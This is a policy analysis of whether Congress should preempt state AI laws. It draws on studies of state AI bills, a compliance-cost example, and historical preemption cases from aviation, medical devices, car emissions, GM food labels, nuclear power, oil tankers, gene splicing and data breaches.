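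The inflation result is weaker than it looks because Parinandi and colleagues used the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. With only about six years of data, their model can't easily separate inflation from anything else that changed nationally. The effect of a nationally reported AI accident would be hard to isolate for the same reason. Local incidents would make a better test, because some states have them in a given year and others don't.

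Two Brookings analyses instead looked for combinations of conditions shared by states with the same outcome. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (2026), Denford, Dawson and colleagues found that younger, wealthier and more Democratic states introduced the most AI bills. They concluded that some states lack the capacity to legislate on AI and others lack the desire. In their follow-up, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (2026), they found that bills also tend to stall in high-income Democratic-leaning states, and speculated that powerful technology companies there slow them down. Neither analysis included incidents.

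Party seems to matter less for passing bills than for introducing them. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) found that 62% of the AI bills signed into law in 2025 came from states that Trump won in 2024. He won 31 of the 50 states, also 62%, so this is about the share we would expect if party made no difference.

The structure of the legislature may matter more. Khan and colleagues found that referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote on an AI bill. *Regulating AI* (2026) cites a study in which states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. But a legislature already interested in regulating AI is more likely to create such a committee, so that interest may explain both the committee and the laws.

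Le and colleagues come closest to testing whether earlier events affect which AI policies pass. They had a language model predict whether each policy would pass and scored its predictions on a scale where guessing gets about 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. The model scored 0.80 from the text of each bill and 0.89 when it also had a dated list of preceding events. But the jurisdiction alone was enough to score 0.86. Le and colleagues did not separate accidents from other events, and even a large improvement in prediction wouldn't prove that the events affected the outcome.

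Better studies would need better incident data. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that reported incidents can rise because systems became more dangerous, more people used them, or journalists paid more attention. Debate over a bill could itself attract that attention and so increase the number of reports. Reports can also come long after the incident. The average delay for 75 self-driving incidents was 170 days, so a researcher who used the report date could conclude that a law came before the accident that prompted it.

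### When one rule is better than many

Economists often argue that the most local government able to manage a problem should do so, if it bears the full effects of its decisions. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, state rules work best when markets differ from place to place, local regulators know them well, and consumers gain more from tailored rules than companies lose from having rules that differ by state. National rules work best when companies benefit from large scale, or when regulators need expertise that would be wasteful to duplicate in every state.

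Suppose a safety rule costs a developer $2 million in testing and $300,000 in legal work and paperwork. If several states adopt overlapping rules, the developer can test once and repeat only the legal work and paperwork, but if the rules clash, it must also test separately for each state.

| Number of differing rules | Cost if they overlap | Cost if they clash |
|---|---|---|
| One | $2.3 million | $2.3 million |
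| Two | $2.6 million | $4.6 million |
| Ten | $5.0 million | $23.0 million |

Replacing ten overlapping rules with one would save the developer $2.7 million, or $54 million across 20 such developers. Keeping the ten rules would then be justified only if they were worth, on average, over $5.4 million more to each state's residents than a single national rule. If the rules clashed, that threshold would be $41.4 million.

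A mortgage-screening rule that fits the local housing market might well be worth that much. There is less reason for Ohio and Oregon to use different tests for whether a model can help build a weapon. But trying different tests has value as an experiment, since nobody yet knows which work best.

Paperwork burdens small companies most. Ten overlapping rules would cost a developer $5 million, which is 0.5% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in revenue but 25% for one with $20 million. Cato makes this argument for preemption, although the heaviest duties in the state frontier laws don't apply to developers that small.

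States also have little reason to consider how their rules affect people elsewhere. Cato warns that a company might withdraw a product from the whole country to avoid breaking one state's law on AI models. But a state's legislators could also require too little if they don't count the safety benefits to people in other states. Fu and Phillips-Robins warn that a single national regulator, on the other hand, could become a bottleneck, as critics say the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have.

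### Is the patchwork the real complaint?

Companies may mostly object to the regulation itself and use the patchwork as a more respectable argument against it. In the example above, replacing two overlapping rules with one would save a developer only $300,000, while abolishing both would save $2.6 million. Even with ten rules, abolishing them all would save nearly twice as much as replacing them with one.

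Some evidence supports this explanation. The moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 included no national rule, so it would have done much more than fix inconsistencies between state laws. Its supporters often cited more than 1,000 state AI bills, but the Consumer Federation of America pointed out that Dean Ball, an official in Trump's science and technology office, had said only a few dozen were substantive regulation. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins found that the feared chaos of conflicting state rules had not occurred. Cato itself recommended preemption "before a patchwork creates problems".

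The complaint may still be sincere. A company can reasonably try to prevent a patchwork of state laws before it has to pay to comply with one, and small companies have more reason than large ones to worry about duplicated paperwork. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025) makes the case for startups. Not all industries want less regulation, as the Idaho bail insurers showed.

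A better test of why companies want uniform rules is what they would accept to get them. Companies that mainly dislike inconsistency should support a federal rule as strict as the strictest state's, or an agreement that lets one filing satisfy every state. They should also have little objection when one state copies another's law word for word. A company that opposes all three is objecting to the burden of the rules.

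The federal rules that AI companies are willing to accept also affect whether Congress will preempt state laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude from earlier technologies that federal regulation is most likely when companies fear a growing number of state rules more than a single federal one, because they can then make a deal with legislators who want strong rules. Food manufacturers, for example, got uniform nutrition labels only as part of a law with tough federal standards. If AI companies offer only a weak federal rule or none, legislators who favor regulation have little reason to give up existing state laws.

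## When has Congress overridden the states?

Writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Fu and Phillips-Robins looked for patterns in how Congress has treated state laws on earlier technologies. Three of their findings matter most for AI. Congress usually sets a federal rule when it displaces state ones, and it rarely takes over a whole policy area. It tends to act after conflicting state laws have started to multiply but before they become entrenched.

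Four of their cases are documented well enough to check these findings. Accidents preceded the federal laws on aviation and medical devices, but not those on car emissions or on labels for genetically modified (GM) food. States lost some power in all four, so the cases can show how preemption happens but not how often. Regulation developed differently for nuclear power, oil spills, gene splicing and data breaches.

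### Aviation: an accident without a patchwork

On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, and all 128 people on board died. The Federal Aviation Administration (2022) counts 65 midair collisions in the United States between 1950 and 1955, when air traffic was growing much faster than the system for controlling it. In the spring of 1958, airliners collided with military jets twice within a month, killing 49 people over Las Vegas and 12 over Maryland.

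The day after the Maryland collision, Senator Mike Monroney and Representative Oren Harris introduced bills to create a single aviation agency. Monroney had often criticized existing aviation policy, according to the encyclopedia entry *Federal Aviation Act (1958)*. President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act three months later.

The plan for the agency was older than the 1958 crashes, which makes this a less clear example of a focusing event than it looks. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower*, Eisenhower asked a retired general, Edward Curtis, to study the country's aviation needs in February 1956, four months before the Grand Canyon collision. Curtis recommended an independent agency in May 1957, and the administration hoped to send Congress a bill in January 1959. The 1958 collisions brought the law forward by at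 least several months and may have made it easier to pass, but Congress would probably have considered much the same agency without them.

The Grand Canyon collision had already led Curtis to publish part of his advice before finishing the study, and in August 1957 Congress created a temporary board to start modernizing air traffic control. The board was due to expire in 1960, which gave Congress a deadline for setting up something permanent.

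States played almost no part in this. Federal regulators already required a federal license for every pilot and aircraft, even for flights within one state. In the mid-1940s, Rhyne's *Federal, State and Local Jurisdiction Over Civil Aviation* found that most states required the federal license too. Only four accepted a state license alone for flights within their borders. Airlines therefore had little reason to ask Congress for relief from the states. The main pressure for a new law came from the president's advisers and the two committee chairmen.

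The confusion was mainly among federal agencies. At one point, 75 interagency groups had some responsibility for aviation, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit noted in *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive Corporation* (2016). The 1958 act put one civilian administrator in charge of the airspace that civilian and military aircraft shared. The act had no express preemption clause, and its savings clause preserved other legal remedies.

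Fu and Phillips-Robins describe the agency as designed to replace state law with "a uniform and exclusive system" of federal regulation. That wording comes from a U.S. Supreme Court ruling fifteen years later, *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal, Inc.* (1973). Even the dissenting justices agreed that Congress had meant to keep states from regulating aircraft in flight. But they said the act's purpose was to consolidate powers scattered within the executive branch, which fits the history better.

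The *Burbank* case concerned a noise curfew. Burbank, California, had banned jets from taking off between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., which affected one regularly scheduled flight, a Sunday-night service to San Diego. The Court held, five to four, that federal regulation of aircraft noise was so pervasive that it left no room for a local curfew. The majority relied on a 1972 noise law as well as the 1958 act, and worried about congestion if many cities copied Burbank. It also admitted that nobody knew what the eventual remedy for aircraft noise would be.

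Protection against collisions almost certainly improved, although the act let the armed forces ignore the traffic rules in an "urgent military necessity". Gelder (1959) pointed out in *Air Law* that they could decide for themselves when one existed. Families could still sue under state law over a badly designed aircraft, as the Third Circuit confirmed in *Sikkelee*. People living near airports were worse off, because a law that Congress had passed to prevent collisions helped defeat their city's noise rule.

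### Medical devices: stronger rules, fewer lawsuits

About 2.2 million American women used the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive device, between 1970 and 1974. According to a House report, it had been linked to 16 deaths and 25 miscarriages by mid-1975. By early 1976, injured users had filed more than 500 lawsuits seeking over $400 million. The opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) contain these figures and much of the history of the law that followed.

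Other devices killed more people than the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine device. A Senate report attributed 512 deaths to heart valves and 10 to intrauterine devices of all kinds. But intrauterine devices accounted for about 8,000 of the roughly 10,000 injuries in the report. The Dalkon Shield may have become the best-known failure because many of the women it injured had been healthy before they used it, and they could all name the same product.

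States began regulating medical devices before Congress did. In 1970 California began requiring state approval before anyone could sell a new device there, and by 1976 there were 13 state statutes on devices. The Dalkon Shield went on sale only in 1970, so its failure can hardly have prompted California's law.

Senator Edward Kennedy, who sponsored the federal bill, told the Senate that it always gave consumers the benefit of the doubt. The justices' opinions don't describe any campaign by manufacturers for preemption. Justices Stevens and Ginsburg thought Congress included a preemption clause because of the new state approval systems.

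The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing a safety or effectiveness requirement "different from, or in addition to" the federal one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can exempt stricter state rules, and the House report named California's system as a good candidate. The FDA also interpreted the clause narrowly, treating a state requirement as preempted only if it had a specific federal counterpart.

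Congress replaced state rules with substantive federal review. Before 1976 the federal government did not review medical devices before they went on sale. Afterwards, makers of the riskiest new devices had to prove that they were reasonably safe and effective, and the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application. But a manufacturer could avoid that review by showing that its device was "substantially equivalent" to one already exempt from it. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave full approval to 32, about 1% of the total.

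The 1976 act displaced some lawsuits under state law as well as state approval systems. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst inside Charles Riegel's coronary artery during surgery, and he and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, under New York law. Their case had weaknesses, since the doctor had inflated the catheter beyond its rated pressure and used it in an artery that the label warned against, but no jury considered them. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that a duty enforced through a lawsuit counts as a state "requirement", so patients could not sue over the safety of a device with full FDA approval.

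Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, argued that juries see the patients a device has injured but never those it has helped. Ginsburg replied in her dissent that drug companies had faced state lawsuits for decades despite an equally rigorous FDA approval process, and that Congress had shown no sign of wanting to treat devices differently. Stevens accepted her history but voted with the majority on most of the case because he thought the clause's wording covered more than Congress had intended.

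Patients can still sue if a manufacturer breaks FDA rules. An earlier ruling also allowed suits over devices that had used the easier route, so manufacturers are best protected from lawsuits when the FDA has checked their devices most carefully. This makes sense if the FDA rarely makes mistakes, but it leaves no remedy for a patient harmed by a fault that the agency missed. Members of Congress introduced three bills in 2009 and 2010 that would have reversed the ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, but none became law.

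On balance, the 1976 act made patients safer, but it hurt a group that Congress does not seem to have considered. The Supreme Court settled 32 years later that the act could block lawsuits. A federal AI law that displaced state "requirements" on model safety could do the same, unless it had a savings clause like the one in the aviation act.

### Car emissions: smog, and a special deal for California

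Los Angeles smog got worse over years, without a single dramatic event, and in the early 1960s California responded with the country's first limits on car emissions. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, carmakers first opposed the limits. Once the limits were law, carmakers argued that California was a special case and that neither Congress nor other states needed to copy it. But when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own limits, the carmakers asked for national standards.

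In 1965 Congress let the executive branch write national vehicle emission rules, and in 1967, after a long fight, it overrode state rules on vehicle pollution. Only California could ask for a waiver to keep enforcing its own standards. Carmakers had learned that they could cope with two sets of standards, but not many more.

Most Americans clearly benefited from this, since their states had no emission limits. California kept its own program and could make it stricter. The other states could no longer write different standards, so they couldn't test whether another approach worked better than the federal or California one.

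The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has granted California more than 100 waivers and had never treated any of them as a federal rule, according to Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards*. In February 2025 it relabeled three of them as rules. That made the waivers less secure, because Congress can cancel a recent agency rule by a simple majority, even in the Senate.

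Congress canceled all three waivers, and President Trump signed the resolutions in June 2025. Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025) explains that one waiver had let California require electric vehicles to make up 35% of new car sales in 2026 and 100% in 2035. The other two covered trucks and emissions of nitrogen oxides. This override, which also involved no accident, left federal emission standards in force in California but did not replace the state's electric-vehicle targets.

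The EPA then tried the same maneuver again. It sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026 and relabeled another two in July, according to a federal court in *California v. U.S. Env't Prot. Agency*. California sued, and in September the court stalled the plan. The California Attorney General said in a statement that federal standards should be "a baseline to protect our future, not a ceiling to limit ...". California is also fighting the 2025 repeals in a separate lawsuit, which trade groups were still trying to join in 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

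### Food labels: one state and no accident

In 2014 Vermont required food producers to label GM ingredients. Nobody had been hurt, and most experts agreed that GM foods posed no additional risk. Vermont's was the only such law to take effect. Connecticut and Maine had passed labeling laws that would take effect only if enough other states passed similar laws, and about half the states were considering bills or ballot initiatives.

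The Grocery Manufacturers Association, a food industry trade group, first challenged Vermont's law in court, and the two sides dropped the case after Congress acted, according to Reinhart's *GMO Labeling Bill Sets National Disclosure Standard*. The industry also wanted a federal override. Fu and Phillips-Robins judge that it worried less about Vermont remaining an exception than about the rule itself and other states copying it.

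The top Republican and the top Democrat on the Senate Agriculture Committee proposed the compromise on June 23, 2016, a week before Vermont's law took effect. They used a bill that had begun as a renewal of a marine research program and had passed both chambers in different versions the year before. Supporters presented the compromise as urgent, and *GMO Labeling Bill Is A Pen Stroke Away From Becoming Law* (van Laack and Carvajal, 2016) describes its effect as preventing a "state-by-state patchwork". President Obama signed it on July 29, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect.

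The U.S. Congress' *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2016) gave the Department of Agriculture two years to write a national labeling rule. The first of its two preemption clauses displaces state requirements that differ from the national rule. On its own, that clause could have let Vermont keep its labels until the national rule existed. But the second clause displaces state GM labeling requirements without mentioning the national rule. Harrison and Jackson (2017), two lawyers writing for the supplement industry, concluded that the second clause took effect immediately. Food companies could stop following Vermont's rules and wait for the national one, as Benesch told its clients in *Obama Signs New Federal GMO Labeling Law* (2016).

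The federal standard is weaker than Vermont's in several ways:

- A manufacturer can choose between text, a symbol and a digital link. A package with a link may carry only the words "Scan here for more food information" or an updated equivalent, plus a phone number, so it need not mention genetic engineering at all.
- A food counts as bioengineered only if it contains modified genetic material and the change could not have come about through conventional breeding or in nature.
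- Restaurants and very small manufacturers are exempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Labeling Genetically Engineered Foods* (2016) adds that small manufacturers can give a website or phone number instead.
- The department can audit a company's records and publish a summary, but it cannot recall food that lacks the required label.

Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Labeling Flying Pig Bacon and Not Much Else (For Now)* (2016), considered the narrower federal definition an improvement because Vermont's was vague enough to include foods that weren't genetically modified. Vermont shoppers still lost a label they already had, while shoppers elsewhere were promised one, although they might need a phone to read it. None of them became less safe, because the dispute was about information rather than a known danger.

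### How the cases compare with the common account

None of these four cases went through all five steps of the common account of AI politics.

| Step | Aviation | Medical devices | Car emissions | GM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accident raises attention | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| States act before Congress | No | Yes, but California acted before the harm was known | Yes | Yes |
| State rules diverge | No | Probably | Only a threat | Only a threat |
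| Companies seek a national rule | No sign of it | No sign of it | Yes | Yes |
| Congress preempts | By implication | Yes | Yes, except for California | Yes |

In these four cases, accidents led to stronger federal regulation that also preempted state law, and companies pushed for preemption only where there had been no accident. Four cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Just after a disaster, legislators want to be seen protecting people, so it is a bad time for an industry to ask for relief from state safety laws. If an AI accident did lead companies to seek and win preemption, none of these cases would be a close precedent.

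Fu and Phillips-Robins are right that Congress usually supplies a replacement. All four original laws had one, although the 2025 waiver repeals did not. But the replacement can arrive late. The FDA's reading of the device law left a state rule in force until a specific federal rule covered the same subject, while the food law ended Vermont's labels up to two years before a national label was due. This timing would matter a great deal in an AI law that told a federal agency to write safety standards later. If state laws ended when the president signed it, developers might have no binding rules until the agency finished, which might take longer than expected.

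The second finding, that Congress rarely preempts an entire field, holds for the text of the laws. The aviation act preserved lawsuits, the device law let the FDA exempt state rules, and the emissions law made an exception for California. But court rulings in 1973 and 2008, and Congress itself in 2025, later took more authority from the states than the text seemed to. The food law is the clearest exception to the finding. It bars state labeling rules for restaurant meals and seeds, which the federal standard does not cover, so no government can require those labels unless Congress changes the law. The law does preserve existing legal remedies.

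The finding about timing needs the most revision, because only the device law came after many states had passed laws. One state had emission limits when carmakers asked for national standards, and one had a labeling law for genetically modified food in force when Congress overrode it. In both cases, the prospect of more state laws was enough to prompt a push for federal law. Food manufacturers likewise started lobbying Congress over nutrition labels in the late 1980s, when numerous states were still considering bills. An AI company that asks for preemption before a real patchwork of state laws exists is therefore acting much as carmakers and food companies did.

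How established a state's program is seems to matter more. Twice Congress displaced state rules on a subject where California already had a working program, and both times it left California a way to keep that program. Congress made no exception for Vermont's labels, which had been in force for four weeks. Vermont's rule also had less scientific support, which may explain the difference just as well. Still, a state can probably bargain better for an exception if developers already follow its AI law than if the law has yet to take effect.

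## When have state rules survived a national accident or scare?

Congress has not always overridden the states after an accident or scare drew national attention. States or cities kept much of their authority over nuclear power, oil tankers, gene splicing and data breaches.

### A ban on new reactors, for economic reasons

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the federal government alone regulates radiation safety at nuclear plants. States decide how much electricity they need, what kinds of plant should supply it and what customers pay. A state can't tell a utility how to build a reactor's cooling system, but it can block a plant whose power it doesn't need.

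California used that second power in 1976, three years before the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities were keeping spent reactor fuel in pools meant for short-term storage, because they had expected to reprocess it and never did. The legislature barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven method of permanent disposal. The pressure to act came from Proposition 15, a ballot initiative that would also have blocked new plants. Legislators wrote their alternative to take effect only if voters rejected the initiative, and voters rejected it that June.

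Proposition 15 cited the threat of harm to California's land and people, while the legislative committee behind the alternative called the waste disposal problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning". If the pools filled up, reactors might have to shut down, at a cost nobody could predict.

Two utilities sued in 1978 and won in the trial court, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). The majority said a ban based on safety would have been invalid, because the federal government occupied the whole field of nuclear safety, but it accepted California's economic explanation without much scrutiny. Justice White wrote that legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and that a state could stop new plants anyway by refusing them permission one at a time.

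Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens, agreed with the result but thought that a state choosing between energy sources should be free to consider the risk of a meltdown. His position seems more sensible, because the majority's rule let a state reject reactors for almost any reason except safety, which worried many voters most. Tarlock (1983), in *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, notes that the ruling surprised many observers.

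A state law's stated purpose can determine whether it survives. If Congress gave a federal agency sole authority over the safety of AI models, a state might still be able to limit data centers' electricity use, as long as its reasons concerned the power grid.

Congress nearly ended California's ban while the case was in the courts. In April 1982 the Senate adopted without debate an amendment declaring that a new nuclear waste law satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal method. The House removed the language "to insure that there be no preemption", and the final law followed the House version.

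Three Mile Island left this division of power largely intact. Federal regulators tightened their rules on operator training and emergency planning. In 1980 Congress authorized states to set certain siting and land-use requirements for nuclear plants, and Oregon's voters barred new plants until there was a federal waste site, much as California had.

New federal rules unexpectedly gave local governments power over nuclear plants. To get an operating license, a plant needed a workable emergency plan for the surrounding area, which was hard to draw up without local help. Suffolk County, New York, refused to take part in emergency planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island. The plant was finished but never entered commercial service.

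In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that federal safety regulation did not prevent a jury from awarding punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination. Juries could therefore punish a nuclear company for carelessness even though states couldn't write safety rules for it. *State regulation of nuclear power and national energy policy* treats this ruling and the 1983 one as together changing the limits of federal preemption.

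### What the savings clause saved after the *Exxon Valdez*

States and Congress had regulated oil tankers long before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989. After the *Torrey Canyon* spilled its cargo off the English coast in 1967, Congress passed the Ports and Waterways Safety Act of 1972, and Washington State adopted its own tanker rules. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down several of Washington's rules, including a limit on tanker size, but it had already upheld state laws that made polluters pay for spills.

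After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled more than 11 million gallons of oil, both governments acted again. The federal Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made those responsible for a spill liable for cleanup and damages. It also phased in double hulls and required escort vessels for single-hulled tankers in certain waters, including Puget Sound, the inlet that leads to Seattle and Tacoma. Two savings clauses preserved states' authority to impose "additional liability or requirements" relating to oil discharges.

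Washington's legislature wanted the "best achievable protection" from spills and created an agency to write the rules. Four of these rules went on to the Supreme Court for detailed review:

- Crews had to complete a series of training courses and drills.
- Crew members had to be proficient in English.
- The navigation watch generally had to include at least two licensed officers, a helmsman and a lookout.
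- Ships had to report certain accidents to the state, even if they had happened on the other side of the world.

Intertanko, a trade association whose members owned or operated more than 2,000 tankers, sued. Thirteen foreign governments complained that different rules in different parts of the United States would cause "uncertainty and confusion". The trial court upheld all the rules, and the appeals court upheld all but one, relying heavily on the savings clauses.

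In *United States v. Locke* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. The savings clauses appeared in the part of the act about liability and compensation, while other parts dealt with ship construction and crews. Under the clauses, nothing in "this Act" or two other named laws would affect state authority, but the list did not include the 1972 act, which already reserved tanker design, operation and crewing to the federal government. The Court concluded that the clauses protected state liability laws but not state rules about how to run a ship.

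The Court struck down all four rules. It sent the remaining rules back to the lower courts and left states some room to deal with "the peculiarities of local waters", such as a narrow or shallow channel. Washington could still argue, for example, that Puget Sound needed a larger watch in poor visibility. It could not require training that a crew would have to complete before reaching the state.

This reading of the text is reasonable, but it is in tension with the Court's later ruling on medical devices. In the tanker case, a clause saving state "requirements" did not save rules on crew training, while in the device case a clause displacing state "requirements" also displaced lawsuits. The statutes and their histories differed, but in both cases the states lost more than a casual reader of the text might have expected. A savings clause in an AI law would be safer if it named the kinds of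 state law it preserved and the other federal laws it overrode.

In the tanker case, the Court also did not start by assuming that federal law left state rules in place, because Congress had regulated shipping since 1789. It had started with that assumption in the nuclear case because states had long regulated electric utilities. An AI company's lawyers would presumably describe a state law as a regulation of interstate commerce, and the state's lawyers would call it consumer protection.

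### Gene splicing in Cambridge

In the mid-1970s, biologists were learning to move genes from one organism into another. Some feared that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. Nobody had been hurt, but scientists publicly debated the risks at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Harvard then planned a special laboratory for the work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and a local weekly newspaper ran an exposé.

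The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, released safety guidelines on June 23, 1976. Cambridge's city council held its first hearing the same day. At a second hearing two weeks later, it voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that the guidelines classed as more dangerous, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reported that the council extended the moratorium by three months.

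The council also appointed a board of residents to study the question. Its members included a nurse who was also a social worker, an infectious disease doctor, and a former city councillor. The City of Cambridge asked them to judge whether research at the second-highest of the four containment levels might harm public health, and to review the NIH guidelines as part of that work. The board recommended allowing the research under extra conditions.

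In February 1977 the council turned their recommendations into an ordinance. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*, Mayor Alfred Vellucci had fought for a complete ban but lost, then voted for the ordinance, making the decision unanimous. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* required institutions to prepare a safety manual and train their staff, and created a city committee to oversee the work.

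Berkeley and San Diego also tried to regulate research at their universities, and in 1977 Congress considered national legislation. Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Paul Rogers sponsored the leading bills but disagreed over how to regulate the research and how far federal rules should override local ones. Many biologists lobbied against legislation, fearing that a law would be hard to loosen once the risks were better understood. Meanwhile, evidence grew that the weakened bacteria used in most experiments survived poorly outside the laboratory. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that autumn, and the push for legislation faded.

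The NIH guidelines filled much of the gap because university scientists depended on NIH grants. A laboratory that ignored the guidelines risked its funding, so the agency could enforce them without a new law. It could also revise them as evidence came in, and it relaxed them repeatedly starting in 1978. The agency could not enforce them this way against companies that used their own money, but Cambridge's ordinance also applied the guidelines to private laboratories in the city.

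The city also kept its rules close to the federal ones. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) takes its definitions of regulated material from the NIH guidelines. If the NIH amends the guidelines and the city's health commissioner does nothing for 60 days, the amendment counts as approved. The AI reporting laws in California and New York can similarly defer to a federal standard.

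The moratorium did disrupt some research. Gizmodo reports that Tom Maniatis, then a young assistant professor at Harvard, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor, New York, because of the controversy. But Cambridge later became one of the world's main biotechnology centers, and Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, gives the 1976 debate some of the credit. Having Harvard and MIT in the city surely mattered more. Still, the case shows that a local safety rule need not drive an industry away, and a company choosing a site may prefer a settled rule to an unresolved argument.

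### Fifty laws on data breaches

California passed the first state data-breach law in 2002. From 2003, it required any organization that lost certain unencrypted personal data to tell the Californians affected. In 2005, notification under that law turned a little-known fraud into a national scandal.

ChoicePoint, a company that collected and sold personal records, had sold Social Security numbers and other data to swindlers posing as business owners. It notified affected Californians because state law required it. According to *Information Brokers* (Welborn, 2005), ChoicePoint announced the full problem, covering about 145,000 records, only after those notices became public. Consumer advocate Mierzwinski (2005) told a Senate committee that attorneys general in other states then pressed the company to notify people nationwide. Later counts put the number of people affected at 163,000.

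The breach law came first and made the harm visible, and the publicity then led to more laws. The common account of AI politics instead starts with an accident. AI incident reporting could also make harms visible and lead to more laws, but California's SB 53 sends reports to a state office, while the breach law required a letter to each person affected.

Stevens (2006), in *Data Security*, counted 22 states with data security laws by December 2005. By June 2009, 44 states required notice of breaches, and by 2018 all 50 did. Most of the early laws followed California's, but they were not identical. Vaaler (2023), in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could*, lists differences in what triggers a notice, what the notice must contain and who can sue. Which laws apply generally depends on where customers live, so a large company with customers nationwide has to follow nearly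 all of them.

Companies asked for a national rule almost at once. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, proposed one in May 2005, three months after the ChoicePoint announcement. In July, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Significant Federal and State Legislative Activity* (2005) described the state laws as "a patchwork of inconsistent requirements".

Members of that Congress introduced almost twenty bills on breach notices. Committees approved three in the Senate and three in the House, but an attempt to reconcile two of the competing House bills failed. Regan (2009), in *Federal Security Breach Notifications*, blames disagreements about preemption, what notices were supposed to achieve, whether they worked and which organizations the law should cover, as well as the number of committees with a claim to the subject. The three House bills came from three different committees.

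After a breach at the Department of Veterans Affairs exposed data on 26.5 million veterans, Congress passed a law for that department. It added notice rules for health records in 2009, but it never passed a general law. In April 2026 House Republicans introduced a broad consumer privacy bill, which Zweifel-Keegan and Botero (2026), in *SECURE Data Act*, call the first major one in years. Under that bill, companies would still have to follow state breach laws, according to Alston & Bird's *One Federal Privacy Bill to Rule Them All*.

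### Did the breach laws work?

The evidence is mixed. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by about 6%. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used reports to the Federal Trade Commission since 2000 to compare each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path until then. The effects depended on the provision:

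| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Companies must also notify a state regulator | About 10% fewer |
| The law also covers certain breaches of encrypted data | About 10% fewer |
| Companies must notify the people affected, or victims can sue | About 3–5% fewer |
| Companies must give notice even when the risk of harm is low | About 5% more |

The last result is odd, since sending unnecessary notices doesn't cause identity theft. Kesari suggests that companies must investigate each breach before they can skip a low-risk notice, and that companies able to investigate tend to have better security.

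Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed these laws. Identity theft could still have fallen, because people who receive a notice can freeze their credit before a thief uses the data. But they also found no fall in misuse of the data over the longer term, which is harder to reconcile with Kesari's results. They think inconsistent standards and poor public information may be the reason, and that a national law might work better.

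The threat of losing customers may also be weaker than legislators assumed. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied Home Depot, a hardware chain that lost 56 million card numbers to hackers in 2014. They compared 188 stores that had a Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with 114 that did not. Customers who wanted to punish Home Depot could switch more easily if a Lowe's was nearby. Over the 11 weeks from the disclosure, the two groups showed no significant difference in sales.

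This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. The margin of error on sales is wide enough to include a relative fall of around 16%. The estimate for store visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss any loss that hit all the stores equally.

What fifty laws cost companies is even harder to estimate. Kesari estimates that covering encrypted data saved consumers about $356 million nationwide, but doesn't weigh this against the cost of compliance. The complaint that a patchwork of laws is costly is therefore plausible, but the cost is still unmeasured after two decades.

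If Kesari's estimates are right, the differences between states had one clear benefit, because the most effective provisions went beyond California's original requirement to notify customers. Federal bills of the time largely copied state laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Security*. If Congress had made the basic notice requirement a national ceiling in 2005, states could not have added the provisions that later worked best. Kesari therefore recommends a federal floor.

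### Conditions that went with survival

| Event | First mover | Divergence | Federal response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | Congress on safety (1954), California on banning new plants (1976) | Some states blocked new plants and others allowed them | Stricter safety rules, with no override of California's ban | States can refuse new plants for economic reasons but can't regulate reactor safety |
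| *Exxon Valdez* spill, 1989 | Congress and Washington State both had tanker rules from the 1970s | Washington's rules on crews and reporting went beyond federal ones | Oil Pollution Act of 1990, with savings clauses | State liability laws survived, but four of Washington's tanker rules fell in 2000 |
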